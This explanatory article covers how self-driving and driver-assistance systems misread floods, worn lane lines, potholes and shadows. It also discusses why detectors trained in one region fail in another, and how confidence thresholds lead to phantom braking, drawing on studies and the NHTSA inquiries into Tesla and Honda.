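On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. This first fix didn't change how the cars judge water, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed in May.

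*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis couldn't navigate flooded streets during a storm on November 18 and caused traffic jams. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) describes a second pause from November 23, which began before the storm arrived. Pausing the whole fleet avoids both kinds of error but leaves riders without service. It also depends on a forecast, so it can't prevent problems from unexpected flooding, such as from a burst water main.

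### Worn and conflicting lane lines

Lane lines are easier to see than holes because they are long and bright. With *f* = 2,000, a line 10 centimetres wide is still about 7 pixels wide at 30 metres. Wear reduces the contrast between the paint and the asphalt. In the earlier figures, paint reflected 45 percent of the light and asphalt 15 percent, a ratio of three to one. If traffic scrapes off four-fifths of the paint, the average along the line falls to 21 percent and the ratio to 1.4.

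The shadow's edge in those figures has a contrast of three to one, so software sensitive enough to detect the worn line will also respond to shadow edges, and probably to tar seams and tyre marks. The threshold trade-off is the same as with potholes. Lidar gives some independent help because road paint usually contains glass beads that reflect light back towards its source, but the beads wear away with the paint.

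Road crews can leave conflicting lines when they shift a lane. They may grind off the old line or cover it with black paint, but the ground strip keeps a different texture from the road around it, and smooth black paint can shine in low sun. The car then detects two plausible lanes. A sharper camera won't resolve the conflict because both sets of marks are on the road, so the software has to use other evidence, such as kerbs, cones, the path of the vehicle ahead or a recent map. A driver-assistance system that relies mainly on painted lines has less of this evidence to use.

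Inspection software could report faded lines before they become a hazard. The Japanese scheme has separate classes for blurred lane lines and blurred crossings. The 2018 dataset includes blurred lines as a type of damage, which many studies don't. The 2021 study of images from several countries left out both blurred-marking classes and kept only three kinds of crack and the "pothole" class.

### Slow down, shift over or take the hit

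Once a car has detected a pothole, it can slow down, steer around it or drive through it. It can steer around a small hole without changing lanes. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If a hole half a metre wide is centred in the path of a tyre 20 centimetres wide, the car must shift at least 35 centimetres to miss it.

The earlier the car starts to move over, the more gently it can do so. At 50 km/h, a smooth 35-centimetre shift spread over 30 metres needs a peak sideways acceleration of about 0.5 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. The same shift over 10 metres needs more than 4, which is a violent swerve. To avoid the hole comfortably, the car has to start moving while the hole is still a 1.6-pixel smudge, before the image is clear.

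*From Cloud to Edge* tested a small model that wrote driver warnings for 1,119 road scenes from a single camera. When the model could recommend any manoeuvre, it advised leaving the lane in 48.4 percent of scenes, although the system could not detect whether the next lane was free. When the researchers limited its formal choices to six actions, all within the lane, that figure fell to 6.1 percent. The remaining advice to leave the lane came from the model's free-text explanations.

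Three people compared these warnings with those of the earlier cloud-based system on 50 scenes, without knowing which system had produced which. They rated the restricted system's warnings safer, at 4.18 out of 5 against 3.65. An AI model acting as judge ranked the cloud-based system higher.

The human ratings are some evidence for slowing down and staying in lane, but the restricted system also gave a target speed far more often, which may have impressed the raters as much as that advice did. It chose "reduce speed" in 97 percent of scenes, so it hardly distinguished between potholes. The raters preferred the cloud system's firmer advice to brake in a few scenes where several large holes blocked the lane. The restricted system also took 1.27 seconds per scene on a workstation, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 18 metres in that time.

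Driving through the hole is sometimes the safest choice, for example with a truck close behind and traffic alongside. The impact can damage the tyre and wheel, and it also jolts the camera. *Towards Increasing the Robustness of Predictive Steering-Control Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2023) uses three-dimensional models of potholes to estimate how far an impact tilts the image that a steering model relies on. If the front of a car with 2.7 metres between its axles drops by 5 centimetres, the camera tilts by about one degree. At *f* = 2,000, that moves the whole image by about 37 pixels. Suspension can reduce the jolt. ClearMotion, which employed one of Ma's co-authors on the review, has built a system meant to anticipate and counteract it.

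### Repairs, fresh paint and shared maps

Fixing the road removes the hazard for every vehicle. Ma and colleagues cite more than 30,000 pothole repairs a year in San Diego alone. But a repair often replaces a dark hole with a dark patch, so software that might have missed the hole may now mistake the patch for one. *RDD4D* adds that patches made with temporary materials soon peel, after which the hole may return. A repair that matches the colour of the old surface would be easier for cameras to interpret, though it would help human drivers little.

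Repainting restores a worn line's contrast if the crew follows the old line exactly or removes it thoroughly. Otherwise, the old and new lines conflict, as described above.

A shared pothole map can alert a car to a pothole that is still too far away for its camera to resolve. Suppose that 5 percent of dark patches on a street are potholes, and that a pothole is four times as likely as any other dark patch to produce the image the camera records. Given that image, the probability of a pothole is about 17 percent. If a recent map entry raises the initial probability from 5 to 80 percent, the same image raises it to 94 percent.

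The map has to be accurate enough for this to work. *Real-time pothole detection with onboard sensors and camera on vehicles* (2025) points out that different vehicles, or the same one on different days, may report the same pothole repeatedly. *iWatchRoad*, which publishes its detections on a public map of India, merges reports less than 2.5 metres apart. That removes duplicates but can also merge two separate holes. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane, so a map entry may show that there is a hole nearby but not which lane it is in.

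Map entries also go out of date. The *iWatchRoad* server marks a pothole as fixed after someone uploads new footage of the repaired road. If software does this whenever it detects no pothole in the new footage, it could wrongly mark one as fixed when a puddle or parked van is hiding it. A map showing no potholes is also weak evidence that the road is undamaged, because the surface may have broken up since the last car passed.

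*iWatchRoad* and Waymo's pilot with the navigation app Waze show that vehicles can collect this information, but not how many holes cities repaired because of it or how many wheel strikes and needless stops it prevented.

Repeated visits could still help cars tell shadows from holes. The shadow of a branch 5 metres up typically moves by a metre or more in an hour, while a pothole stays in place, so comparing morning and afternoon reports should separate the two. A tar repair also stays in place, but driving over it causes no jolt. Combining camera reports with wheel impacts, as Waymo's pilot does, could therefore distinguish all three. However, as cars get better at avoiding the holes on the map, they will record fewer impacts to confirm that the holes are still there.

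## Why models trained on some roads fail on others

A detector can label its training images correctly for the wrong reason. During training, software compares the model's output for each of thousands of images with the label a person gave that image, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. This procedure doesn't measure depth or how hard a wheel would jolt, so it strengthens the model's reliance on any pattern of pixels that goes along with the label.

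Suppose a training set contains 1,000 dark, irregular patches, of which 950 are potholes. A model that reports every such patch as a pothole is right 95 percent of the time, and only its errors on the 50 harmless patches push it towards a better rule. A broken edge would be a more reliable sign of a pothole, but a camera can't resolve one on a distant patch. On a tree-lined street where 50 such patches in 1,000 are potholes, the same rule is wrong 95 percent of the time.

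Darkness is a shortcut here, as it was for the pothole detectors that Sahoo and colleagues trained without enough counter-examples. Testing on more images from the same streets won't expose the shortcut, because it works there too. It fails under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

### How roads differ

Hazards may look different on a new road. *ResiliFlow* (2026) lists camera position, road material, markings, drainage, maintenance and weather among the things that can change between cities. Changing only the vehicle can also make a hazard look different. By the geometry in the previous section, lowering the camera from 1.5 to 1.2 metres makes a distant hole a fifth shorter in the image.

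The new road may also have objects that the training data lacked. A detector usually has a fixed list of classes. If the list has no auto-rickshaw, the three-wheeled taxi common in India, the detector can only mislabel one, for example as a car, or miss it.

Hazards can also be more common on some roads than on others, which changes how often a report is right even if the detector stays the same. For example, a detector might catch 99 percent of hazardous patches and raise false alarms on 1 percent of harmless ones. The table shows its results over 100,000 patches, then repeats the rough-road calculation with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

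| Road | Hazards caught | False alarms | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| smooth: 1 patch in 1,000 is hazardous | 99 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 9% |
| rough: 1 patch in 20 is hazardous | 4,950 of 5,000 | 950 of 95,000 | 84% |
| rough, with more false alarms | 4,950 of 5,000 | 9,500 of 95,000 | 34% |

Engineers call the last column precision. On the smooth road, harmless patches outnumber hazards by 999 to 1, so even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real finds. The same detector has much higher precision on the rough road because hazards are more common there. But a rough road also has more cracks, repairs and loose gravel that resemble potholes, so the false-alarm rate may rise, and if it reaches 10 percent, most reports are wrong again.

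The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02 percent to reach 84 percent precision on the smooth road. A threshold high enough for that may be too strict for rough roads. The problem can go unnoticed in testing, because if half of the patches in a test are potholes, this detector's reports are right 99 percent of the time.

### Pothole detectors in other countries

Arya, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning-based Road Damage Detection for Multiple Countries*, examined whether Japan's road-damage model would work in other countries. They added 9,892 images from India and 3,590 from the Czech Republic and Slovakia to the Japanese data, and evaluated 16 models in 30 combinations of training and test sets. They left out worn road markings because countries judge them by different standards. Such differences in labelling can lower a model's score abroad even if it reads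 the road correctly.

In *BS Dataset*, Benedetti and Bortolotto (2026) measured the gap for potholes alone. They trained six detectors on each of four image collections and tested every detector on all four. The first collection came from Google image searches. The second shows South African roads through a windscreen, and *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* also uses it. The third, RDD2022, covers six countries. The researchers collected the fourth themselves with a phone in a car in central Italy.

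The table gives the average precision of RT-DETR-L, the detector with the best overall scores. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and averages the detector's precision as the threshold is lowered and it finds more of the potholes. A detection counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box, measured as before, is at least 0.5.

| Trained on | Web images | South Africa | RDD2022 | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
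| Web images | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| South Africa | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| RDD2022 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Italy | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The detector averages 0.65 on the collection it was trained on and 0.18 on the others. It does worst in other places when trained on the South African images, perhaps because they show mainly open roads with little traffic.

The datasets differ in more than country. The Italian images are video frames with motion blur and compression, while the web images vary in size and viewpoint. The home scores may also be too high, because the team split the public images at random, so neighbouring frames of one South African pothole could land in both training and test data. That would exaggerate the gap between home and away scores, but the away scores would still be just as low. The public images in these tests all contain potholes,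 so the results also don't measure false alarms on long stretches of undamaged road.

In another test, a pothole detector failed mostly by missing damage. In *PotholeBAF-Net*, Alghamdi and Qasim (2026) used 720 public images to train a model to outline potholes, then tested it on 188 photographs from Taiz, Yemen, without adjusting it for local roads. Precision barely fell, from 0.88 on public validation images to 0.86 in Taiz, but the share of pothole pixels the model found fell from about 0.85 to 0.49. Of the 20 worst images, 15 had more missed pothole area than falsely marked area, four had the reverse, and in one the model missed the damage completely.

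The Taiz test is small, and a photographer framed each pothole so that all of it was visible, which a moving car can't do. It still shows that a low false-alarm count in a new city is weak evidence that a model works well there, because a model can keep its precision by detecting only the damage that looks most like its training images.

Detectors also lose accuracy on ordinary vehicles. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) describes 26,646 labelled images from traffic cameras in Bengaluru, India. The best detector trained on these images scored 0.67 for cars, buses and trucks on a stricter version of average precision. The same detector scored 0.40 when trained on COCO, a general photo collection. Part of the gain comes from learning the cameras' viewpoint, since they are fixed above the street. The evidence for cameras on cars is less exact. *Solving Scene Understanding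 for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) notes that methods that do well on Cityscapes, a collection of images of orderly urban streets, tend to do poorly on images from Hyderabad and Bengaluru.

### Driving models in a new city

*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) finds that most published driving research concentrates on three datasets, which together cover a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard protocol for one of them, nuScenes, trains and tests models on both Boston and Singapore, so it doesn't measure how they perform in a city they weren't trained on.

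Some tests reuse streets from the training data. NAVSIM, a benchmark for end-to-end models, is built from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6 percent of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. A model can score well by memorising the layout of a junction, which is a shortcut, like relying on darkness.

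To measure the effect, they divided the cities into separate training and test areas, which cut the overlap between them to 0.2 percent. They trained each model once on the original division and once on the new one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither version's training data. The score, out of 100, falls when a planned path leaves the road, comes too close to something or makes little progress. Three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when their training data didn't include the place. A model without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points.

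The size of the drop depended on where the training drives had gone. For DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest drop, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Two of the models also draw a map of the road around the car. In familiar places, DiffusionDrive's map was almost as accurate in areas no camera could see as in visible areas, with an overlap of 0.65 compared with 0.66.

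This kind of memory can help a robotaxi that drives the same streets every day, but it becomes a problem when a familiar street changes or when the company relies on the test score to expand to another city. In some scenes, the models reproduced the recorded layout of a place even where the camera images appeared to show a different one.

An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues found contrary evidence. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data of a model called DrivoR and saw no drop on a test that partly used computer-generated views. They concluded that memorised places were unlikely to explain good driving scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the exercise on recorded scenes with two other models, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. The sensorless model lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory doesn't account for the whole drop.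 It is still unclear whether computer-generated views remove the effect or only hide it.

Performance drops more when a model is moved to another country. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a model trained only in Boston in three districts of Singapore. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. The "adapted" columns show the scores after the model had adjusted itself during the test.

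| Test area | Path error (m) | Adapted (m) | Collision rate (%) | Adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so the model had to handle different traffic rules and scenery. Even within Singapore, though, the unadapted model's collision rate was five times as high in Holland Village as in Queenstown, a difference that a single score for the whole city would have hidden.

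### Would more training data solve it?

The usual response is to collect more data. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American standards agency NIST, describes training on every possible road condition as the only known remedy, but one that is very hard to achieve in full. Collecting and labelling real data is slow and expensive, and new situations keep arising on the road.

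Developers can start by training models on the harmless things that cause false alarms. Sahoo and colleagues included them in images without potholes. A dataset from Kazakhstan also labels them. *A multi-scale transformer-enhanced YOLO framework for unified road damage detection* lists 1,700 shadows, 640 patched areas, 480 manholes and 380 stains next to 580 potholes. With these labels, a model has to tell shadows from potholes rather than just leave shadows unmarked. The model scored above 90 percent on most measures, but the test images came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show how well it would make these distinctions in another country. Alghamdi and Qasim also recommend adding such labels. Their model had none and failed on some shadows and repairs.

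Training on local images brings the clearest gains. In Benedetti and Bortolotto's comparison, detectors trained on all three public collections together had average precisions between 0.25 and 0.36 on Italian roads. Adding 4,679 Italian images raised each detector's average precision by 0.22 to 0.33 (RT-DETR-L went from 0.35 to 0.62), so local data made more difference than the choice of detector.

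RT-DETR-L also improved on all three public test sets after the Italian images were added to its training data, but two older detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, got slightly worse on all three. A developer who adds training data from a new city should therefore retest the model on the cities it already covered.

Of the published examples here, the Italian project also comes closest to learning from cases that a fleet flags. The phone recorded video continuously and monitored its accelerometer. When a jolt exceeded a set limit, the phone saved the footage from before the impact for labelling. People then drew the boxes and discarded jolts caused by manholes, speed bumps and hard braking.

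Saving footage when a car jolts captures only the holes that a wheel hits. It misses the most dangerous holes, because drivers steer around them, and false alarms, because a shadow causes no jolt. A fleet could collect the false alarms by also saving footage when a wheel crosses a reported hole without a jolt. Flagged data also contains far more hazards than the road does. A model trained on it may then produce confidence scores that are too high for ordinary streets, for the same reason that the detector in the earlier calculation looks better when half the test images show potholes.

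Synthetic images are cheaper. For African roads, where driving data is scarce, *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds fog, lens flare and the distortions of cheap lenses to real dashcam footage. The paper uses the resulting images to test software that restores degraded images, so any benefit for detecting hazards has yet to be shown. Such effects can also cover only part of the shift, because adding fog to a familiar road does not add a new surface, a new vehicle or a different kind of damage.

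Newer generators produce whole driving videos, but *Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data* (2026) notes that the videos' physics is less realistic than their appearance. This flaw is serious for dark patches. If a generator draws pothole shadows that don't match the direction of the sun, a model can learn the mismatch as a new shortcut. Vassilev and colleagues warn that training on synthetic data can worsen performance on real roads.

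### Adapting a model to a new region

Labelling road images often costs more than collecting them, since any car with a camera can collect them. *PROBE* (2025) uses unlabelled images from a new region to adapt a road-damage detector before it is used there. The method groups small pieces of these images into ten typical patterns and feeds the patterns into a general-purpose vision model as extra input. It then trains a few added layers so that the model's internal representations of images from the old and new regions have similar averages. The detector still learns to recognise damage from labelled images of the old region.

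On one benchmark, this raised average precision from 42.5 to 50.3 on a scale of 100, and on a harder one from 23.1 to 38.1. An ordinary detector needed labels for 10 percent of the first benchmark's training images to reach a similar score, 50.5. With labels for only 1 percent, *PROBE* reached 54.5. This is a useful reduction in labeling, but a detector that scores 38.1 still misses a lot of damage and makes many false reports. Scores also depend heavily on which regions are used for training and testing. The same method scored 89.5 on Indian images after training on Japanese ones.

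Adaptation can also continue while the car is driving, as in the Singapore test, where it recovered 10 to 36 percent of the lost path accuracy and reversed 8 to 46 percent of the rise in collisions. The recovery was smallest in Holland Village, the district with the largest losses. Continued adaptation also creates a problem for safety engineers, because a model that keeps changing on the road is no longer exactly the one they tested.

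*RoCA* (2025) reports another partial improvement for the move from Boston to Singapore. Its method lowered the same driving model's path error from 0.544 to 0.492 metres and its collision rate from 0.114 to 0.096 percent. Both starting figures are much lower than most in the table above, so how large the problem appears depends on how the model is trained and scored.

Driving policies also need adapting to new cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a policy from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh by training it against a reward, without recordings of local drivers. The adapted policy clearly outperformed the unadapted one in both cities. This training addresses how a car behaves among other traffic, so the car may still stop for a shadow that its perception system mistakes for an obstacle.

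### Larger models and models that read

A larger or more broadly trained model may rely less on any one shortcut because its training covers more kinds of road, but it still needs relevant examples. *BMD-45* (2026), a study of 45,986 traffic-camera images from Bengaluru, tested detectors trained on existing traffic collections and a model that finds objects from written descriptions. All scored only moderately. The study concludes that scale is not enough without varied viewpoints, regional vehicle types and difficult scenes.

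Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, are the most ambitious version of this remedy. Their training text may explain that trees cast shadows and that a tar repair is flat. Alghamdi and Qasim suggest using such a model to teach concepts such as "shadow" and "repair patch" to a small detector that runs in the car, but they have not tested the idea.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) compared seven learned driving models in a simulator, on familiar kinds of route and on changed ones. Its score combines the quality of the driving with the share of routes completed successfully. On average, the models' scores fell 16.3 percent on the changed routes. SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, had the best score of the sensor-based models on familiar routes, at 80.9, but its score fell 23.1 percent on the changed ones. The scores of two sensor-based models not built on a vision-language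 model fell 15.1 and 16.5 percent. Language training wasn't enough to prevent SimLingo's drop, but the comparison doesn't prove that it did harm, because SimLingo differs from those two models in other ways as well.

Better perception would not have closed the gap either. One of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, gets privileged information about the scene directly from the simulator, so it has no camera images to misread, yet its score still fell 25 percent. TransFuser++, the only model that combined a camera with lidar, had the best score on the changed routes, 67.5. That is consistent with the case for measuring distance directly, but one model is too few to show that lidar was the reason.

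## How a doubtful detection turns into sudden braking

A confidence score usually changes gradually as a car approaches a dark patch, but the threshold turns it into a yes or a no. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the score for a tree's shadow rises from 0.46 to 0.52 between one camera frame and the next. The evidence has barely changed, but the planner now has a hazard in a previously clear lane and must stop the car in the remaining distance.

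Stopping from speed *v* within a distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. At 50 km/h, if the score crosses the threshold 30 metres from the patch, the car must slow at 3.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. At 15 metres the figure is 6.4, an emergency stop. If the score then falls back to 0.48, the car releases the brakes after jolting its passengers violently on an empty road. Drivers call braking for a hazard that does not exist phantom braking. Developers can make it less severe by adding a lower threshold at which the car only slows gently.

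### When braking is worth it

To weigh missed hazards against needless stops, developers can put a cost on each. Let *p* be the probability that a patch is a real hazard, C_stop the cost of a needless stop, and C_hit the cost of driving into a hazard. A stop is wasted only if the patch is harmless, so on average stopping costs (1 − *p*) · C_stop. Driving on costs *p* · C_hit on average. Leaving aside the third choice of asking a person, the car should brake when

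*p* > C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit)

If a needless stop counts as 2 units of harm and a missed hazard as 100, the limit is 2/102, or about 2 percent. Among patches at that limit, roughly 49 stops in 50 are needless. A car that followed the rule perfectly would still stop for many shadows, so phantom braking doesn't by itself prove that the developers set the threshold badly.

Harm scores of 2 for a needless stop and 100 for failing to brake suit a pedestrian better than a pothole. If the worst likely result of hitting a pothole is a bent wheel rim, with a score of 10, the probability limit for braking rises to 2/12, or 17 percent. The dark patch in the earlier map example had about a 17 percent chance of being a pothole, so the expected harm would be about the same whether or not the car braked. With a truck close behind, a needless stop might score 50, which would raise the limit for the same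 pothole to 83 percent.

The rule also assumes that stopping prevents all of the harm. If the car is so close that braking would prevent only half the harm, C_hit counts for half as much, and the 2 percent limit rises to almost 4 percent.

Developers can't simply use these limits as detector thresholds, because a confidence score is not necessarily a probability. They can instead count the errors at several thresholds and weight them. In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) ran PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, on recorded street scenes. They counted 3,046 objects on the road, up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The last two columns below show the total errors, first with the weights of 100 and 2, then with every error counting the same.

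| Threshold | Missed objects | False alarms | Total cost | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 2,248 | 242 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 2,230 | 135 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 3,490 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 9,018 | 99 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 54,200 | 542 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.2 if a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.3 if the two are equally bad. Under the fifty-to-one weighting, the seemingly neutral threshold of 0.5 gives a weighted total of errors four times as high as 0.2 does. The totals also don't show how erratic the detector can be in single cases. At 0.3, most of the missed objects were partly hidden, but one was a cyclist in plain view. In another scene, changing the threshold by 0.1 made the detector miss a truck directly in front of the car.

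### What a needless stop costs

The main danger is a rear-end collision. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a shadow. A driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. With a two-second gap it would have stopped in time, so the harm from the same mistake depends heavily on traffic that the first car's forward cameras don't show.

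Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes such a chain in Phoenix. A Waymo braked for a cat but hit it, and the cat ran away. Several cars ran into the Waymo and into each other. An airbag went off, but no person was hurt. The cat was real, but a sudden stop for a shadow would have left the drivers behind with the same problem.

Needless stops also make drivers trust the system less, and a safety function can't prevent crashes if drivers leave it off. In The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022), one owner describes an episode so harsh that his pregnant wife asked him not to use cruise control while she was in the car.

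### Rare errors over many miles

A car judges its surroundings many times a second, so even a very low error rate can produce frequent false hazards. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars averaged 20 mph, the software judged ten frames a second, and one frame in a million contained a false hazard. At 1,800 frames per mile, the software would see a false hazard about every 556 miles, or about 490,000 times over the whole distance. A private car driven 12,000 miles a year at the same speed would have about 22 a year.

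A car can reduce false alarms by braking only when a detection appears in several consecutive frames, but this works less well for shadows, because the errors they cause tend to persist from one frame to the next. If a shadow that triggers a false detection in one frame has a 90 percent chance of doing so in the next, 81 percent of the false alarms survive a three-frame test. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million cubed, and the test would eliminate nearly all false alarms.

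Waiting also delays the response to real hazards. Suppose the detector finds a real obstacle in 80 percent of frames, independently from one frame to the next. The first detection takes 1.25 frames on average, but three in a row take 4.8. At ten frames a second, the difference is 0.35 seconds, or 5 metres at 50 km/h. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared that would have stopped just short of the obstacle instead hits it at about 30 km/h. Braking lightly at the first detection and hard at the third in a row would recover part of that distance, but would cause more small, needless slowdowns.

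### Checking one sensor against another

Comparing the camera with lidar can work better than waiting, because even a persistent shadow doesn't affect the distances lidar measures. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the two sensors' detections. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5 percent of hazards and each raise false alarms on 1 percent of harmless patches, and their errors are unrelated. If the car brakes only when both detect a hazard, false alarms fall to 0.01 percent, but misses rise to almost 10 percent. If it brakes when either one detects a hazard, misses fall to 0.25 percent, but false alarms rise to 2 percent.

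Requiring lidar to confirm each detection works well for dismissing shadows, but it would also discard many real potholes, because lidar barely registers a shallow hole at 30 metres.

Each added sensor also produces its own false alarms. Metal reflects radar strongly, so a steel plate in the road or a bridge overhead can produce an echo as strong as a vehicle's. A radar that can't distinguish heights can't separate a bridge from a truck parked under it. If developers program the software to ignore stationary echoes, these false alarms stop, but the radar also no longer warns about the truck. Lidar can cause false alarms when its pulses bounce off spray or low branches.

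Buerkle and colleagues designed a more selective way of combining reports. Their monitor runs alongside the main detector and looks for objects the detector missed. It starts with the lowest lidar beam, which normally lands on the road just ahead, and works upwards, measuring the slope from each point to the next. While the slope stays under 5 degrees, it treats the points as road. Where the slope is steeper, it scores the points from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to belong to an obstacle. Anything high enough for the car to pass beneath scores 0.

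The monitor keeps every point that scores above 0.9. For points between 0.5 and 0.9, it runs two neural networks, one that reads the lidar data and one that labels camera pixels, and keeps the point only if their scores are high enough. The networks can therefore add an obstacle, but they can't delete one that the height rule has clearly found. The points the monitor keeps fill an occupancy grid, which the software compares with the main detector's object list.

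| System | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| height rule alone, sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| height rule alone, strict setting | 15 | 41 |
| full monitor | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars alone at 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars at 0.5 with the monitor | 4 | 62 |

The full monitor missed 0.13 percent of the objects, and 1.9 percent of its reports were false. Combining it with the detector improved the trade-off between misses and false alarms. With each miss weighted at 100 and each false alarm at 2, the combination totals 524, less than a quarter of the detector's best result. It also made fewer errors, 66 compared with the detector's 79. The four missed objects were all behind nearer vehicles that the monitor did find. Many of its false alarms came from overhanging branches, plants at the road's edge, and spray behind another vehicle.

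These results are probably somewhat too favourable, because the test frames came from the same drives as the frames that trained the lidar networks, and the study counted a cluster of neighbouring false cells as a single alarm. The experiment also provides little evidence about dark patches. PointPillars uses lidar, so shadows were unlikely to cause errors, and the monitor treats everything at or below road level, including potholes, as drivable.

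Tesla reduced the kinds of sensor it used when it stopped fitting radar to its North American Model 3 and Model Y cars, starting in May 2021, The Washington Post reports. Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that phantom braking happens when developers don't set the decision threshold properly. He added that other companies cross-check several types of sensor, and that it is harder to be sure with only one.

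The timing gives his argument some support. The Post counted 107 complaints of phantom braking in three months, compared with 34 in the 22 months before. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the report that closed the regulator's Tesla inquiry, notes that some of Tesla's complaint and field data lined up with the move to cameras alone. But a software recall and a wave of press coverage fell in the same months, so radar can't fully explain why there were fewer complaints before.

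There is a reasonable case for using only cameras. They cost less, and the software never has to choose between sensors when their readings conflict. The Model 3 that IIHS tested in 2018 had radar and still slowed near tree shadows. Complaints later fell to a handful without Tesla putting radar back, though fading publicity may explain part of the fall.

The argument against relying on cameras alone is that the same problem can affect all of them at once. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas after crashes in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected fault was that the software failed to detect that its view had degraded and to warn the driver properly. The regulator closed that evaluation in March 2026. The argument for lidar is strong for flat shadows, though developers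 still have to set a threshold.

### The phantom braking record

Of the large sets of complaints, only Tesla's has a documented link to shadows, and the link is loose. NHTSA opened its inquiry on February 16, 2022, covering an estimated 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It had received 314 complaints from owners by then, up from 99 at the end of 2021. When the inquiry closed, owners had filed 1,182 complaints, and reports from all sources, mostly Tesla's records, came to about 25,900.

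Owners typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in the lane. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, about half that of an emergency stop. Most owners pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no crashes or injuries, and on June 29, 2026 it closed the case without requiring anything of Tesla, citing the low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

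NHTSA does not say how many complaints mention shadows, and it did not establish that shadows triggered the braking. Owners who spoke to The Washington Post or filed complaints blamed other things, with several pointing to oncoming trucks on two-lane roads. One driver's car slowed from 25 to 15 mph for a plastic bag, a real but harmless object.

The Tesla inquiry concerned braking while cruise control or the company's steering-assistance systems were in use. Automatic emergency braking, or AEB, is a separate function that brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision. Tesla recalled a version of its Full Self-Driving software in October 2021 because of false AEB activations, which it attributed to a software update rather than to shadows.

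Honda's case also involves AEB, and the reported harm is much worse. NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas in February 2022. In April 2024 it widened the inquiry to around 3 million, including Accord and CR-V models, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reports 2,876 complaints, 93 injury incidents and 47 crashes that may be related. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (NHTSA, 2025) describes a second engineering analysis, opened in January 2025, that covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles.

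Honda owners reported braking with no apparent obstruction ahead. A shadow or a radar reflection could explain this equally well, and the complaint counts don't distinguish between them. According to *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. The harm in the Honda and Tesla cases may differ partly because different functions were involved. Emergency braking acts late and hard, so the driver has less time to cancel it.

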